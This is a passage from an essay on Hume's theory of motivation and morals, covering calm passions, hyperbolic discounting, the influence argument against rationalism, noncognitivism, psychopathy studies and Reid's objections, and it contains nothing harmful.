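Broome's argument begins from the fact that preferences may seem circular only because the options are not fully described. Mamou gives an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You would take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but if offered the two apples, you would politely take the small one. These preferences seem circular, but they are consistent once the descriptions include what you leave your friend,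 because taking the big apple and leaving her an orange is different from taking it and leaving her the small apple.

Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that he would feel like a coward if he stayed at home after refusing to go mountaineering, but not after refusing Rome. Staying at home is therefore two different options, and his ranking of the resulting four is consistent. From best to worst, they are: staying at home having refused Rome, going to Rome, going mountaineering, and staying at home having refused mountaineering.

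But anyone can do what Maurice did. John can say that tiramisu chosen over panna cotta is a different option from tiramisu chosen over cannoli, and then his preferences are not circular either. He can even deny that the trader brought him back to where he started, because he did not choose his original tiramisu over panna cotta. If people may always redescribe their options like this, no set of choices can violate transitivity.

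Broome considers two ways of giving the rule some force. The first counts two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people distinguish options as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between options that do not differ in such a way. Under either, John could no longer escape the rule by mentioning what he had turned down, unless it is rational to care about that. But both solutions imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, even when they are consistent with all the person's other preferences, and a Humean cannot accept this. Broome concludes, in a passage that Mamou quotes, that the Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

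The philosopher James Dreier tried to save the moderate position by asking what Maurice cares about. According to Mamou, Dreier would allow the redescription if Maurice minds refusing to go mountaineering, but not if he failed to notice the circle or noticed it and did not care. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer staying at home, having refused Rome, to going mountaineering. Maurice can only imagine this choice, because mountaineering is not available when the alternatives are home and Rome.

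Mamou objects that this test gives the wrong result for a woman he calls Mauricette. She makes the same three choices as Maurice, but only because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home whatever the other options are, so she fails the test, although her preferences seem reasonable. But Mamou agrees with Dreier that the Humean position can still be defended. He argues that decision theory starts from a description of the options that includes everything relevant to the person choosing, and does not determine whether that description is legitimate.

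This is the best answer available to the moderate Humean, because what John cares about is a fact about John. If he does not mind which dessert he turned down, he cannot honestly use it to redescribe his options, and the rule applies to him. But the Humean needs a way to find out what John cares about without inferring this from his choices. Otherwise every circle of choices would be evidence of some further thing he cares about, and nobody could be inconsistent, just as the woman who cancelled her appointment could not fail to pursue her end. John's feelings, including any embarrassment when someone points out the circle, may provide some independent evidence.

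The Humean therefore has to choose whom the consistency requirement applies to. She can perhaps remain moderate if it applies only to people who do not care about the differences that would excuse them, but then anyone who sincerely cares about such differences will not count as inconsistent. If she wants it to apply to everyone, she has to say that some differences are not worth caring about. A critic could then ask why the day of the week, which matters so much to Parfit's man, is not one of them.

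## Why does it feel as if reason opposes passion?

Hume answers that people mistake calm passions for reason. If his opposition step is right, reason alone never holds anyone back, yet most people seem to remember it doing so. Qu, in *Hume's (Ad Hoc?) Appeal to the Calm Passions*, describes a student who reluctantly revises for a test instead of going to a party. She feels a wish to go and no wish to revise, so it seems to her that reason kept her from going. Hume has to say that another passion kept her at her desk, and that she did not recognise it as a passion.

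### Why calm passions pass for reason

Hume thinks that people who don't look closely mistake two activities of the mind for each other if they feel the same. Reasoning, such as adding up a bill, usually involves no emotion, though Hume makes exceptions for the loftiest philosophy and the quibbles of scholastic philosophers. Some desires also involve little noticeable emotion, and Hume says they are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". When one of these desires moves a person to act, she notices no emotion and attributes the action to reason.

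These calm desires are of two kinds. The first are instincts, among which Hume lists benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children. In *Hume's Theory of Motivation*, Daniel Shaw gives the example of a parent who plans the family budget, thinking that the children will never get through university unless a certain amount is set aside each month. Looking inward quickly, the parent would notice only this sort of thought, but Hume would say that a calm kindness to children also motivates the parent.

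The second kind is a general appetite for good and aversion to evil, "consider'd merely as such". Hume uses "good" and "evil" to mean pleasure and pain, or whatever brings them. The student may want her life to go well without picturing any particular pleasure. Garrett, in *Hume's Geography of Feeling in A Treatise of Human Nature*, argues that this desire is calm because its object is so abstract, and cites Hume's story about the Athenian leader Themistocles.

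Themistocles told the Athenians that he had a plan that would greatly benefit them but had to stay secret. They had him explain it to Aristides, whom they trusted. The plan was to burn the assembled fleet of the Greek states. Aristides reported that nothing could be more advantageous or more unjust, and the people unanimously rejected it. A historian had praised them for this, but Hume is less impressed because they knew the benefit only "under the general notion of advantage". He thinks the details would have tempted them much more.

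The same sort of desire can be calm on one occasion and violent on another. Hume lists resentment among the calm desires, but in the next paragraph he says that someone who has suffered an injury often feels a violent wish to see the offender punished. Garrett explains that a passion is violent because of the felt agitation that comes with it, and the same sort of desire can bring a lot of agitation or very little.

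Thomas Reid later complained that Hume was changing the meaning of words. "Calm passion" sounds like a contradiction today, but it was less strange in 1739. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *17th and 18th Century Theories of Emotions*, philosophers of the period generally preferred calm emotions and thought only certain kinds of passion were turbulent.

### Calm and violent, weak and strong

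It is easy to assume that a calm passion must be a weak one. Hume, in *Of the causes of the violent passions*, denies this. A passion is violent if it disturbs the person who has it, and strong if it has a large influence on what she does. There are therefore four combinations:

- A passion can be calm and strong. A woman has left for work at six every morning for twenty years because she wants a comfortable old age. She hardly ever feels this desire, but it settles how she spends most of her days.
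- It can be calm and weak. A man would quite like to know Italian, and in six years he has read one chapter of the textbook.
- It can be violent and strong. A father sees his daughter fall into a canal and jumps in after her, terrified.
- It can be violent and weak. A woman who is terrified of flying shakes all the way to her seat, but she still flies to her sister's wedding.

Hume thinks that strong passions often become calm once they no longer face the opposition that causes agitation. When a passion has become "a settled principle of action", habit and its own force have made everything else give way to it. When two passions conflict, he thinks the conflict produces a new emotion that makes the predominant passion more violent. He uses this to explain why people want what is forbidden, and why a sense of duty that fails to overcome a passion tends to inflame it.

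This account fits the woman who leaves for work at six better than it fits the student, whose wish to revise conflicts with her desire to go to the party. She stays at her desk, which suggests that the wish to revise is the predominant passion. If so, the conflict should make it more violent, and she should notice it easily. Hume could answer that the desire to go to the party predominates in her thoughts all evening, and so becomes the more violent passion even though she doesn't act on it. That is plausible, but he uses "predominant" differently when he calls a settled passion "the predominant inclination of the soul", since that passion directs conduct.

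### Strength of mind

When a calm passion conflicts with a violent one, Hume thinks that either can win, depending on the person's character and present mood. He criticises philosophers for supposing that only one of the two ever directs the will. The prospect of the greatest good does not always move people, but they also resist violent passions to carry out their plans, so the present uneasiness that Locke thought determines the will does not always do so either.

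Hume says that what people call strength of mind "implies the prevalence of the calm passions above the violent". The student has this strength for at least one evening. Hume considers it a virtue, and adds that nobody has it so constantly as never to give in. He can therefore admire many of the same people as philosophers who praise the rule of reason, while giving a different account of how those people's minds work.

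Resentment can be calm, so a man might spend ten years patiently ruining his former business partner and, on the last day, overcome a violent rush of pity for him. By Hume's definition this man has strength of mind, but few people who recommend following reason would hold him up as an example. Hume could reply that strength of mind is like courage, which is usually good but makes a bad man more dangerous.

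In an interview published by the American university William & Mary, Radcliffe says that Hume emphasises habits of mind. Someone prone to envy, for example, could make a habit of thinking about other people's good qualities and her own accomplishments. This fits Hume's view that custom makes passions calm. Hume is less hopeful about resisting pleasures that are close at hand.

### Why the nearer good wins

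Hume says that the same good causes a violent passion when it is near and only a calm one when it is remote. He attributes this to the imagination. People are constantly aware of where and when they are. To think about something distant, the mind has to pass over everything in between, and the present keeps interrupting it. The interruptions make the idea fainter, so it arouses a weaker passion. Hume says that a man will not listen if you talk to him about his condition in thirty years but will if you talk about tomorrow, and that people are more upset by a mirror breaking at home than by a house burning down hundreds of miles away.

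Hume thinks that distance in time weakens the passions more than distance in space does. A merchant in the West India trade worries about what is happening in Jamaica, but few people dread accidents in the remote future. His explanation is that the parts of space all exist together, so the mind can move across them smoothly, whereas moments exist only one at a time. He adds that thought moves forwards in time more easily than backwards, so a future event affects people more than a past one at the same distance. This might explain why Parfit's hospital patient hopes that his pain is already over, but it would not show whether that hope is reasonable.

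In *Of the origin of government*, Hume uses this theory to explain why people break rules of justice that they know are in their interest. When he thinks about what he will do in a year, he always resolves to choose the greater of two goods, whether or not it will then be the nearer one. From so far away, the difference in their distance disappears and he notices only which is better. As the time approaches, "a new inclination to the present good springs up", and he finds it hard to keep his resolution.

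Hume says that the distant view gives rise to what "in an improper sense we call reason". Suppose a man calmly resolves in January to save his December bonus. In December he remembers the resolution but wants to spend the money on a holiday. He will probably say that his reason is struggling with his passion. On Hume's account, both the resolution and the temptation come from passions, and the passion behind the resolution was calm because its object was nearly a year away.

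A later model, which economists and psychologists call hyperbolic discounting, makes this change of mind easy to calculate:

value = amount / (1 + days of delay)

Suppose a man can have £50 today or £100 in two days. He values the £50 at 50 and the £100 at 100/3, or about 33, so he takes the £50. Ten days earlier, he would have valued the £50 at 50/11, or about 4.5, and the £100 at 100/13, or about 7.7, so he would have planned to wait for the larger sum. He values the two equally, at 25 each, one day before the £50 is due, and after that he abandons his plan.

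Impatience alone does not produce this reversal. If every day of delay halved the value of a sum, the man would still take the £50 today, since the £100 would be worth only £25 to him. But ten days earlier the £50 would have been worth twice as much as the £100, so he would never have planned to wait. Hume's theory of the imagination implies that remote goods have less influence, but that holds on either formula. To explain why people change their minds, he also needs his claim that small differences in distance vanish when both goods are far away. He presents this claim as something he has observed in himself, and most people who have made resolutions will recognise it.

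Hume reports that he tried to cure himself by reflection, the advice of friends and repeated resolution, but none of them worked. He concludes that people cannot change this part of their nature, but they can change their situation. They can appoint magistrates who have an immediate interest in enforcing justice, so that breaking the rules no longer brings a short-term benefit. The man with the bonus could do something similar by acting on his calm passion in January, before the violent one arises, and asking his employer to pay the bonus straight into a pension.

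### Is there any evidence for calm passions?

A rationalist can accept everything Hume says about timing and still claim that reason made the January resolution. The formula does not settle the matter either, since it contains only amounts and delays. Hume needs evidence for calm passions beyond the actions he uses them to explain.

Barry Stroud argued in *Hume* (1977), in a sentence that Qu quotes, that Hume "does not prove, or even make very plausible" the claim that a feeling or passion must be present whenever someone acts. Shaw, in the second part of *Hume's Theory of Motivation*, reports Stroud's complaint that Hume has no independent reason to assume faint feelings where people notice none. The student seems to be a counterexample to Hume's theory. If Hume can always answer such cases by adding a passion that nobody noticed, it is hard to see what could count against his theory.

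Hume's appeal to hidden calm passions looks uncomfortably like a kind of explanation he himself objected to. Some philosophers held that every kind action has a hidden selfish motive, and in the moral *Enquiry* he blamed their theory on a "love of simplicity, which has been the source of much false reasoning".

A follower of Hume can reply that we know passions by their effects, and that inferring a cause from its effects is legitimate. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from disturbances in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified it, but they could then confirm the inference by finding the planet with a telescope. The evidence for a calm passion likewise needs to include some effect other than the action the passion was introduced to explain.

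Hume's theory predicts such effects, because he holds that a change of situation can turn a calm passion into a violent one. Suppose the parent who was planning the budget learns that someone has stolen the education fund, or that one of the children is seriously ill. If the parent is distraught, that is evidence of affection for the children, independent of the budget. Someone who had paid into the fund only because a court ordered it would probably react differently. The egoist's theory does badly on a test like this, since people often remain kind when they have nothing to gain.

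On Shaw's view, as Qu reports it, a calm passion is a disposition to have a certain desire if one thought about the relevant object. This would explain why the parent notices no tenderness while doing the sums. But Hume could not easily accept this view, because he treats passions as perceptions and says we never need to suppose that they exist unperceived.

Qu thinks that calm passions are felt, though faintly. Hume says that they produce "little emotion", which is not the same as none, and if people confuse them with reasoning because the two feel alike, calm passions must feel like something. *Imperceptible Impressions and Disorder in the Soul* similarly argues that calm passions are felt too, and that violent ones differ by disrupting a person's usual thinking. On this view, the student felt her wish to revise but misclassified it, as an inexperienced drinker might taste cherry in a wine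 and call it strawberry. Hume says that people cannot be mistaken about their own impressions, but Qu replies that Hume leaves room for mistakes about what kind of impression they are having.

Qu grants for the sake of argument that many people in the student's position would still report a belief and no desire. He thinks Hume can outweigh this evidence because his theory is simpler. Passions plainly set people's ends in many cases, and a rationalist has to add reason as a second source of ends. Hume also has a rule that the same effect always comes from the same cause. But the comparison is closer than Qu suggests. Hume needs fewer kinds of motive, but he has to add a passion to the student's mind that the rationalist doesn't need. His rule is also doubtful, since matches and lightning both start fires. Qu answers that heat and fuel are the deeper cause of both fires, but a rationalist could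 also look for a deeper cause shared by motivation from reason and from passion.

Stroud's solution is to suggest that wanting something may just be a state in which believing that an action will lead to it moves you to perform that action, rather than a feeling. On this view, the student wants to pass her test whatever she feels. Qu objects that a rationalist could accept this definition and say that reason itself puts people in such a state. Hume's claim would then be true by definition, but Clarke would no longer have any reason to reject it.

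The evidence from changed situations is more useful to Hume than simplicity or a new definition. If the student would panic on hearing that she had failed, she probably cared about the test while revising. But a rationalist can agree, and say that she came to care because she saw that she ought to.

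## Does it follow that morality does not come from reason?

It follows only if moral judgements move people without help from any further passion, and Hume never argues that they do. His reasoning, the influence argument, comes early in Book 3 of the *Treatise* (3.1.1.5–10), where he turns his claim about motivation against the moral rationalists:

1. Morality influences people's passions and actions.
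2. Reason alone has no such influence.
3. So morality does not come from reason alone.

By "morality" Hume means people's opinions about right and wrong. Suppose the woman who thinks it would be wrong to take her colleague's umbrella walks home in the rain. Her opinion has stopped her from doing something she wanted to do. Hume says that common experience is full of such cases, where "the opinion of injustice" deters people from acting and the opinion of obligation moves them to act. He adds that nobody would take such pains to teach morality if it had no effect, and that philosophers class ethics as a practical subject for the same reason.

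According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume still thinks people need reason to establish the facts before they can judge anyone accurately. The woman, for example, would change her mind if she worked out that the umbrella was her own. Hume denies only that a being with reason but no feelings could tell virtue from vice.

### What the premise about morality has to mean

As it stands, the argument is invalid. Meteorologists reach their forecasts by reasoning, and those forecasts influence what people do, even if Hume is right that reason alone does not. This is possible because a forecast influences only people who already care about the weather. Moral opinions might likewise come from reason and move only those who already want to do what is right.

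In his introduction to *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, Pigden finds four statements of the argument in Hume's text and rejects three of them on these grounds. The fourth is closer to valid, but only because in it Hume denies that reason has any influence at all, which is more than he tried to prove in Book 2.

Hume therefore needs a stronger first premise, that moral opinions move people by themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this claim controversial and says that Hume offers no support for it. His evidence doesn't support it either. Pigden points out that warnings on cigarette packets would be pointless too if they had no effect, yet they work only with the help of a desire. He says parents teach children which things are right and also teach them to want to do those things.

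Pigden thinks most people end up with a general desire to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. He imagines getting two appeals to write letters as a member of the human rights organisation Amnesty International. The first is for a Peruvian philosopher whose politics he likes, and he writes gladly. The second is for a man arrested in Egypt who belongs to a sect that Pigden finds repellent. If he followed his sympathies, he would leave this man in prison, but he writes anyway because he wants to do what is right.

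The philosopher Michael Smith thinks that attributing a desire to do as one ought to good people misrepresents them. In his view, a good husband rescues his wife because she is his wife, not because husbands ought to rescue their wives and he wants to do as he ought. Smith calls wanting to do as one ought, in this sense, a fetish. Pigden answers that what needs explaining is why people in general, inquisitors as well as saints, tend to live by their moral opinions.

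Smith's husband is not much help to Hume, because he acts from love and may not have made a moral judgement at all. The letter to Egypt is a better test, since a moral judgement plainly made the difference there, but both sides can explain it. Pigden sees a judgement together with a desire to do right. An opponent could say that this "desire" is just what it feels like when the judgement moves him. Hume needs the opponent's description to be correct, but he gives no reason to prefer it.

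### Can something inactive produce something active?

Hume also relies on the general principle that "An active principle can never be founded on an inactive." Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, lists it as a separate premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates it as the claim that if one thing alone cannot produce an effect, and another thing does produce it, then the first alone cannot produce the second. The encyclopedia calls this doubtful, and counterexamples are easy to find. A key-cutting machine cannot open a front door, but it can make a key that does.

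Hume might object that the key can't open the door until someone turns it. If the key turned itself, the machine would have opened the door indirectly. So the principle seems easier to defend once he assumes that moral opinions move people on their own.

But Hume then has to decide whether indirect influence counts. If it does, reasoning influenced the smoker who threw away his cigarettes, which threatens premise 2 unless some earlier passion was also at work. If it doesn't, premise 2 is safe, but the principle fails. Reason could then produce the belief that taking the umbrella is wrong, and that belief could move the woman, even though reason itself would not count as moving her. Hume can avoid this dilemma by insisting that the smoker already had an aversion to pain, but that fits badly with *Of the influence of belief*.

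Cohon's interpretation avoids the principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if "reason" means the process of comparing ideas, then "morals" can mean the process of telling virtue from vice. Telling virtue from vice produces motives and comparing ideas does not, so they cannot be the same process. This argument does not depend on what either process causes indirectly, and Hume can allow that some beliefs move people.

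This is probably the most coherent argument anyone has found in the passage, but it would not trouble Clarke much. He thinks that telling right from wrong is just comparing an action with the situation and seeing whether it fits. If this comparison sometimes moves people, the claim that comparing ideas never produces a motive is false. If it never does, telling right from wrong doesn't produce a motive either, and something else moved the woman who left the umbrella. Hume has to show that drawing moral distinctions involves more than comparing ideas.

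Pigden similarly objects that when Hume divided all reasoning into the demonstrative and the causal, and concluded that reason is inert, he left out moral beliefs without argument. That is a little unfair to the *Treatise* as a whole, because Hume argues later in the same section that moral qualities are not objects of either kind of reasoning. But if that argument succeeds, it refutes the rationalists without the influence argument.

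### The oak and the sapling

Hume argues that if reason discovers vice, then vice must be either a relation that people can demonstrate or a matter of fact that they can infer. He thinks people can demonstrate only four relations, including resemblance, and all four also hold between lifeless objects. If vice consisted in any of them, lifeless objects could be vicious.

Hume gives the example of an oak that drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops and kills the oak. The oak caused the sapling to exist, and the sapling caused the oak to die. Hume says the same relations hold when a child murders a parent. Everybody is horrified by the murder but nobody blames the sapling, so noticing these relations cannot be what makes people see the murder as wicked.

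The obvious reply is that the child chose to kill and the sapling did not. Hume answers that the child's will is only the cause of the killing, as the laws of matter are the cause of the oak's death, and that these different causes produce the same relations.

A rationalist should not accept that a son who murders his mother stands in the same relations to her as a sapling does to the parent oak it kills. The son knows who his mother is and what she has done for him, and he means her to die. These are relations between him and her, and a sapling has no such relations to an oak. Suppose another son kills his mother because the brakes on his car fail. She caused his existence and he caused her death, as in Hume's example, but he has not murdered her. If the will were only the cause of the deed and not part of the relation, the relations would be the same in the accident and the murder. Clarke's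 own example was a relation between one rational being and another who is innocent, so a comparison with trees does not test it well.

Hume partly foresees this. He demands that any moral relation hold only between something in the mind and something outside it, and he finds it hard to imagine such a relation. Intending someone's death seems to be one. It is not on his list of four relations, but he admits that he does not know how to answer an opponent who claims the list is incomplete until the opponent names the missing relation.

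Hume has a better fallback argument. Someone could know everything about what the son knew and intended, and still ask what makes his act wicked. The rationalist has explained why the sapling is innocent, but not how reason gets from the son's intention to its wickedness. Clarke would say that the wickedness is self-evident. Locke had hoped for proofs, and Mattey quotes his example, "Where there is no property there is no injustice", which Locke thought as certain as anything in Euclid. It is certain because Locke defines injustice as the violation of a right to something. A thief could accept the definition and the proof without agreeing that stealing is wrong.

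Hume's second example is incest, which people condemn in human beings but not in animals. One answer is that animals lack the reason to see that it is wrong. Hume calls this circular, since an act has to be wrong before reason can see that it is, but he dismisses the answer too quickly. A toddler who tears up a banknote does nothing wrong, because she cannot understand what she is doing and only those who can understand it have duties about it. She has not failed to notice a wrong that was already there. A rationalist can say the same of animals without implying that reason creates the wrong it discovers.

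The objection about lifeless objects also applies to Hume's own theory. If virtue is whatever pleases an observer in a certain way, a pleasing object might be virtuous. In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, Hume replies that pleasures differ in kind. Good wine and good music both please us, but nobody calls the wine harmonious or says that the music has a good flavour. Similarly, the pleasure of contemplating a person's character, without thinking of our own interest, is unlike the pleasure we take in objects. This answer is reasonable, but it makes it harder for Hume to object if Clarke says that unfitness is a special kind of relation, unlike those between trees.

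### Looking for the vice in a murder

Hume then asks whether vice might be a matter of fact. He tells the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side and look for the fact called vice. The reader will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no vice, Hume says, "till you turn your reflection into your own breast" and find a feeling of disapproval. He compares vice to colours and sounds, which many philosophers of his time held to be perceptions in the mind and not qualities of objects.

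A rationalist will say that Hume looks for vice in the wrong way, as if it could be observed alongside the motive and the weapon. We don't find the validity of a proof by inspecting the page either. And even if Hume is right about where the vice lies, reason can discover it there. Pigden reports an example from Norva Lo's contribution to the same volume. A Martian anthropologist with no moral feelings could study human beings, learn what they disapprove of, and correctly infer that they would disapprove of this murder. On Hume's theory, she might then know that it was vicious. Hume could answer that she depends on the feelings of others, and that people could never have drawn the distinction if nobody had felt anything. This is a good answer, but it concerns the origin of moral distinctions and still allows individual moral judgements to be conclusions of reasoning.

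Hume ends the section by remarking that moralists move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Pigden reads this as a point about logic, directed at anyone who hopes to deduce morality from self-evident non-moral truths.

### Are moral judgements beliefs?

Many twentieth-century philosophers drew a bolder conclusion from the influence argument. Eggers, in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, quotes a modern version by Russ Shafer-Landau. In this version, anyone who sincerely judges an action right is necessarily motivated to some extent to do it, but beliefs alone neither motivate nor produce states that do, so moral judgements are not beliefs. On this view, called noncognitivism, the woman who says that it would be wrong to take the umbrella is expressing disapproval or issuing a sort of command, and what she says is not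 true or false in the way that "it is raining" is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* distinguishes noncognitivism from a view it is easily confused with, that someone who calls an act wrong is reporting her own disapproval. Such a report would be true if she disapproved and false if she didn't, so it would express a belief about herself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Hume's ethics describes four readings of what he takes a moral judgement to be. Applied to the umbrella, they are:

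- The woman has a feeling of disapproval, or gives vent to one, and states no fact.
- She describes a feeling, either her own or the one she would have if she considered the matter impartially.
- She states that taking the umbrella is the sort of act that causes disapproval in a suitable observer.
- She has a feeling of disapproval and also a belief, and only the belief is true or false. On Cohon's version, the belief copies the feeling and represents the act as having the quality that she felt in it, much as a belief that something is red draws on the experience of seeing red.

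Hume's words do not settle the matter. He says that when people call an action vicious, they "mean nothing" except that they feel blame when they contemplate it, which sounds like a description of the speaker's feelings. But he also says that people do not infer a character's virtue from the pleasure it gives them. In feeling the pleasure, they "in effect feel that it is virtuous", and the feeling itself constitutes their praise. This second passage gives some support to a noncognitivist reading.

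Pigden argues that noncognitivism does not follow from Hume's argument, and that Hume was not a noncognitivist. The argument can show that moral judgements aren't beliefs only if every belief is a product of reason, and Hume thinks some beliefs come directly from the senses. Someone who looks at a rose and believes it is red has not inferred anything. If vice resembles colour, as Hume says, then "that was vicious" should be true or false just as "that is red" is. Pigden adds that if Hume had been a noncognitivist, his contemporaries would all have misunderstood him badly, since they took him for a follower of Hutcheson, who thought moral judgements could be true.

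The argument also has a logical gap, because Hume says only that moral opinions *often* move people. Even if no belief moves people by itself, the moral opinions that don't move people might still be beliefs. Pigden thinks noncognitivists do best to present their conclusion as the best explanation of the contrast between moral opinions and beliefs, rather than as proven. He rejects this argument too, because he doubts that moral opinions motivate by themselves and thinks that beliefs sometimes do.

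These objections seem decisive against the claim that Hume proved noncognitivism, but less decisive about what he thought. Smith defends a reading on which Hume's moral judgements express desires, though Pigden reports that Smith freely admits he may be reading more into Hume than is there. Richard Joyce, in *Expressivism, motivation internalism, and Hume*, doubts that Hume was an expressivist in any straightforward sense, and allows that Hume's position may be indeterminate in modern categories. It quite likely is, since Hume was asking whether morality comes from ideas or impressions, while modern noncognitivists ask what moral sentences mean.

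Pigden suggests that, for Hume, the feeling moves people and not the belief based on it. A man tastes bad mussels and spits them out because of the taste, not because he believes that they taste bad. In the same way, the woman leaves the umbrella because of the disapproval she feels when she thinks of taking it. This reading fits Hume's theory better than the alternatives, but it makes the influence argument weak against rationalists, because a rationalist would have no reason to grant that moral judgement moves people unaided until he accepted that it begins with a feeling.

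### Smith's moral problem

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith turned the argument into a puzzle about three claims, each of which many philosophers find plausible:

- Moral judgements are beliefs.
- Whoever judges an act to be right is, necessarily, at least somewhat moved to do it, other things being equal.
- Beliefs alone do not motivate, because motivation also takes a desire that the belief did not produce.

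Any two of these claims cast doubt on the third. If the woman's judgement about the umbrella is a belief, and it is bound to motivate her, then a belief can guarantee motivation. If it is bound to motivate her, and no belief can guarantee motivation, then it is not a belief. If it is a belief, and beliefs need the help of a separate desire to motivate, then she could have made the same judgement and felt no reluctance.

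Noncognitivists give up the claim that moral judgements are beliefs, while Thomas Nagel and John McDowell give up the claim that beliefs alone do not motivate. Pigden is an externalist, which means he gives up motivational internalism, the claim that moral judgements are necessarily connected to motivation. Smith tries to keep all three claims by adjusting them. According to Pigden, Smith holds that being rational includes a disposition to desire whatever one believes fully rational people would desire. If the woman is rational and believes that a fully rational person in her place would want to leave the umbrella, she will come to want to leave it. If she is not rational, the judgement may not motivate her.

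Hume never claims that moral judgements necessarily motivate. According to the abstract of *Hume's sentimentalism*, his text supports only a "modally weak" internalism, and Joyce, as Pigden summarises him, argues that neither internalism nor expressivism implies the other. The noncognitivist therefore needs internalism more than Hume does, and a single clear case of someone who makes a moral judgement and is not moved by it would be a bigger problem for the noncognitivist than for Hume.

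### Is there anyone whom moral judgement leaves unmoved?

In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that some people make moral judgements without being motivated by them. Her examples were patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that is important for emotion and decision-making. People who suffer this damage as adults can give ordinary answers on tests of moral reasoning, yet their conduct often deteriorates. Healthy people sweat very slightly when they look at disturbing pictures, which makes their skin conduct electricity better, but these patients show little or no such response.

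The skin measurements are weaker evidence than they look, because they record arousal and a calm passion may involve hardly any. The patients might be moved a little by their moral judgements but more strongly by something else. An internalist can also say that the patients are repeating what they learned to call wrong before their injuries, without judging it wrong now. Another reply is that moral judgement motivates only people whose practical reasoning is intact. Roskies objected that qualifications of this last kind threaten to make internalism trivial. She is right if "intact" just means "moved by one's moral judgements", but not if the impairment also affects other decisions, as it does when such patients make ruinous choices about money. Hume's view allows for such patients, since he thought that nobody lacks moral sentiments completely unless disease or madness has removed them.

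Psychopaths are a more popular example, because many seem to know what other people call wrong. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders. He asked whether acts such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention such as talking in class, would still be wrong if the rules allowed them. The other offenders distinguished between harming people and breaking conventions, but the psychopaths did not. Internalists could conclude that psychopaths don't really make moral judgements, and so are not examples of people who make them without being moved.

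A larger study has weakened this defence. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tested 109 prisoners with a forced-choice version of the task, designed to stop them from calling everything wrong to look good. A prisoner's overall psychopathy score did not predict his performance, although some components of the score did. But Lo's Martian could also sort acts correctly, so an internalist can still deny that the prisoners were making moral judgments rather than just classifying acts.

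The dispute is partly about what counts as a moral judgement, and some philosophers have surveyed the public about this. Shaun Nichols described to students a psychopath who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but does not care. A large majority said that he did understand that it is wrong. Gunnar Björnsson and colleagues (2015) got different results when they tried to repeat the study. In their own surveys, people were more willing to say that an unmoved person *understands* that an act is wrong than that he *believes* it is, and the results suggested that a majority had an internalist idea of moral belief. The difference in wording matters because a person can understand that a chess move is illegal without minding whether anyone makes it. Such surveys can show how people use the word "believe", but they can't establish whether the state people have in mind is a belief, a feeling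 or both.

All of the evidence is a bigger problem for the influence argument than for Hume's psychology. If patients and psychopaths keep their moral opinions when their feelings are damaged, and those opinions then stop moving them, that is roughly what Hume would predict about reason without passion. But it would also mean that moral opinions, like weather forecasts, need help from passion to move people, and the influence argument against the rationalists requires that moral opinions can do so without that help.

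## Did Reid show that reason has ends of its own?

In *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), Thomas Reid argued that reason gives people two ends, their good on the whole and their duty. He showed that people need reason to have these ends, but he did not show that reason by itself makes anyone pursue them.

### Three kinds of principle

By a "principle of action" Reid means whatever incites someone to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* explains it as the last answer to the question "why did you act?", so it is never just a means to something else. In Essay III he sorts these principles into three classes:

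- Mechanical principles need neither will nor intention. They are instincts and habits, such as the instinct that makes a baby cry when it is hurt.
- Animal principles need will and intention but not judgement. A hungry man intends to eat, but his hunger includes no opinion about whether eating would be wise. Reid also puts gratitude, friendship and resentment in this class.
- Rational principles need judgement as well. A man swallows a disgusting medicine because he judges that he will be better off for it in the long run.

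Reid says nobody has ever denied that reason finds the means to people's ends. Hume claims that it does nothing else, which Reid describes as reason serving only "to minister to the principles of action, by discovering the means of their gratification". Reid replies that people could not even think of some ends without reason.

### Good on the whole

His main example is a person's good on the whole, meaning whatever brings her more good than ill over her entire life, as far as she can discover. His argument goes roughly like this:

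1. An animal desire aims at a particular object and takes no account of the consequences.
2. To form the idea of her good on the whole, a person has to compare past and future and weigh the consequences of what she might do.
3. Only a being with reason can do this.
4. As soon as people have the idea, their constitution leads them to desire and pursue its object.
5. So people have an end that they could not have without reason.
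6. When this end conflicts with an animal desire, it ought to prevail.

Reid thinks young children judge what is good only by what they want at the moment. As they grow up, they find that some things they eagerly wanted were not worth what it took to get them, and that some unpleasant things did them good. He thinks people who never got beyond their particular desires would be like a ship without a crew, headed for no port.

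Reid calls the last step "too evident to need, or to admit of proof", but he does appeal to language. People everywhere talk of acting reasonably as well as judging reasonably, and he thinks "acting reasonably" must mean something. Hume could agree, but say that it usually refers to calm passions that people mistake for reason. A phrase can be meaningful and still misdescribe what it refers to, as when people say that the sun rises.

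### Is the dispute about words?

Reid thinks Hume can defend his view of reason as the "servant" of the passions (Hume wrote "slave") only by a "gross and palpable abuse of words". He says Hume stretches the ordinary meaning of "passion" to include people's regard for their good on the whole, which every language calls reason and none has ever called a passion. He also says Hume narrows "reason" to exclude its most important part, the ability to discern and pursue that good.

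Reid overstates how settled ordinary usage was. Hutcheson had already described rational desire as "a calm emotion which calls in the counsel of reason", in a textbook that Boeker quotes in *Active Powers of the Human Mind*. Boeker adds that Reid defines the passions narrowly and is not very sensitive to Hume's sophisticated account of them. Reid describes the passions as blind desires, but many of the passions in Hume's account respond to what people learn.

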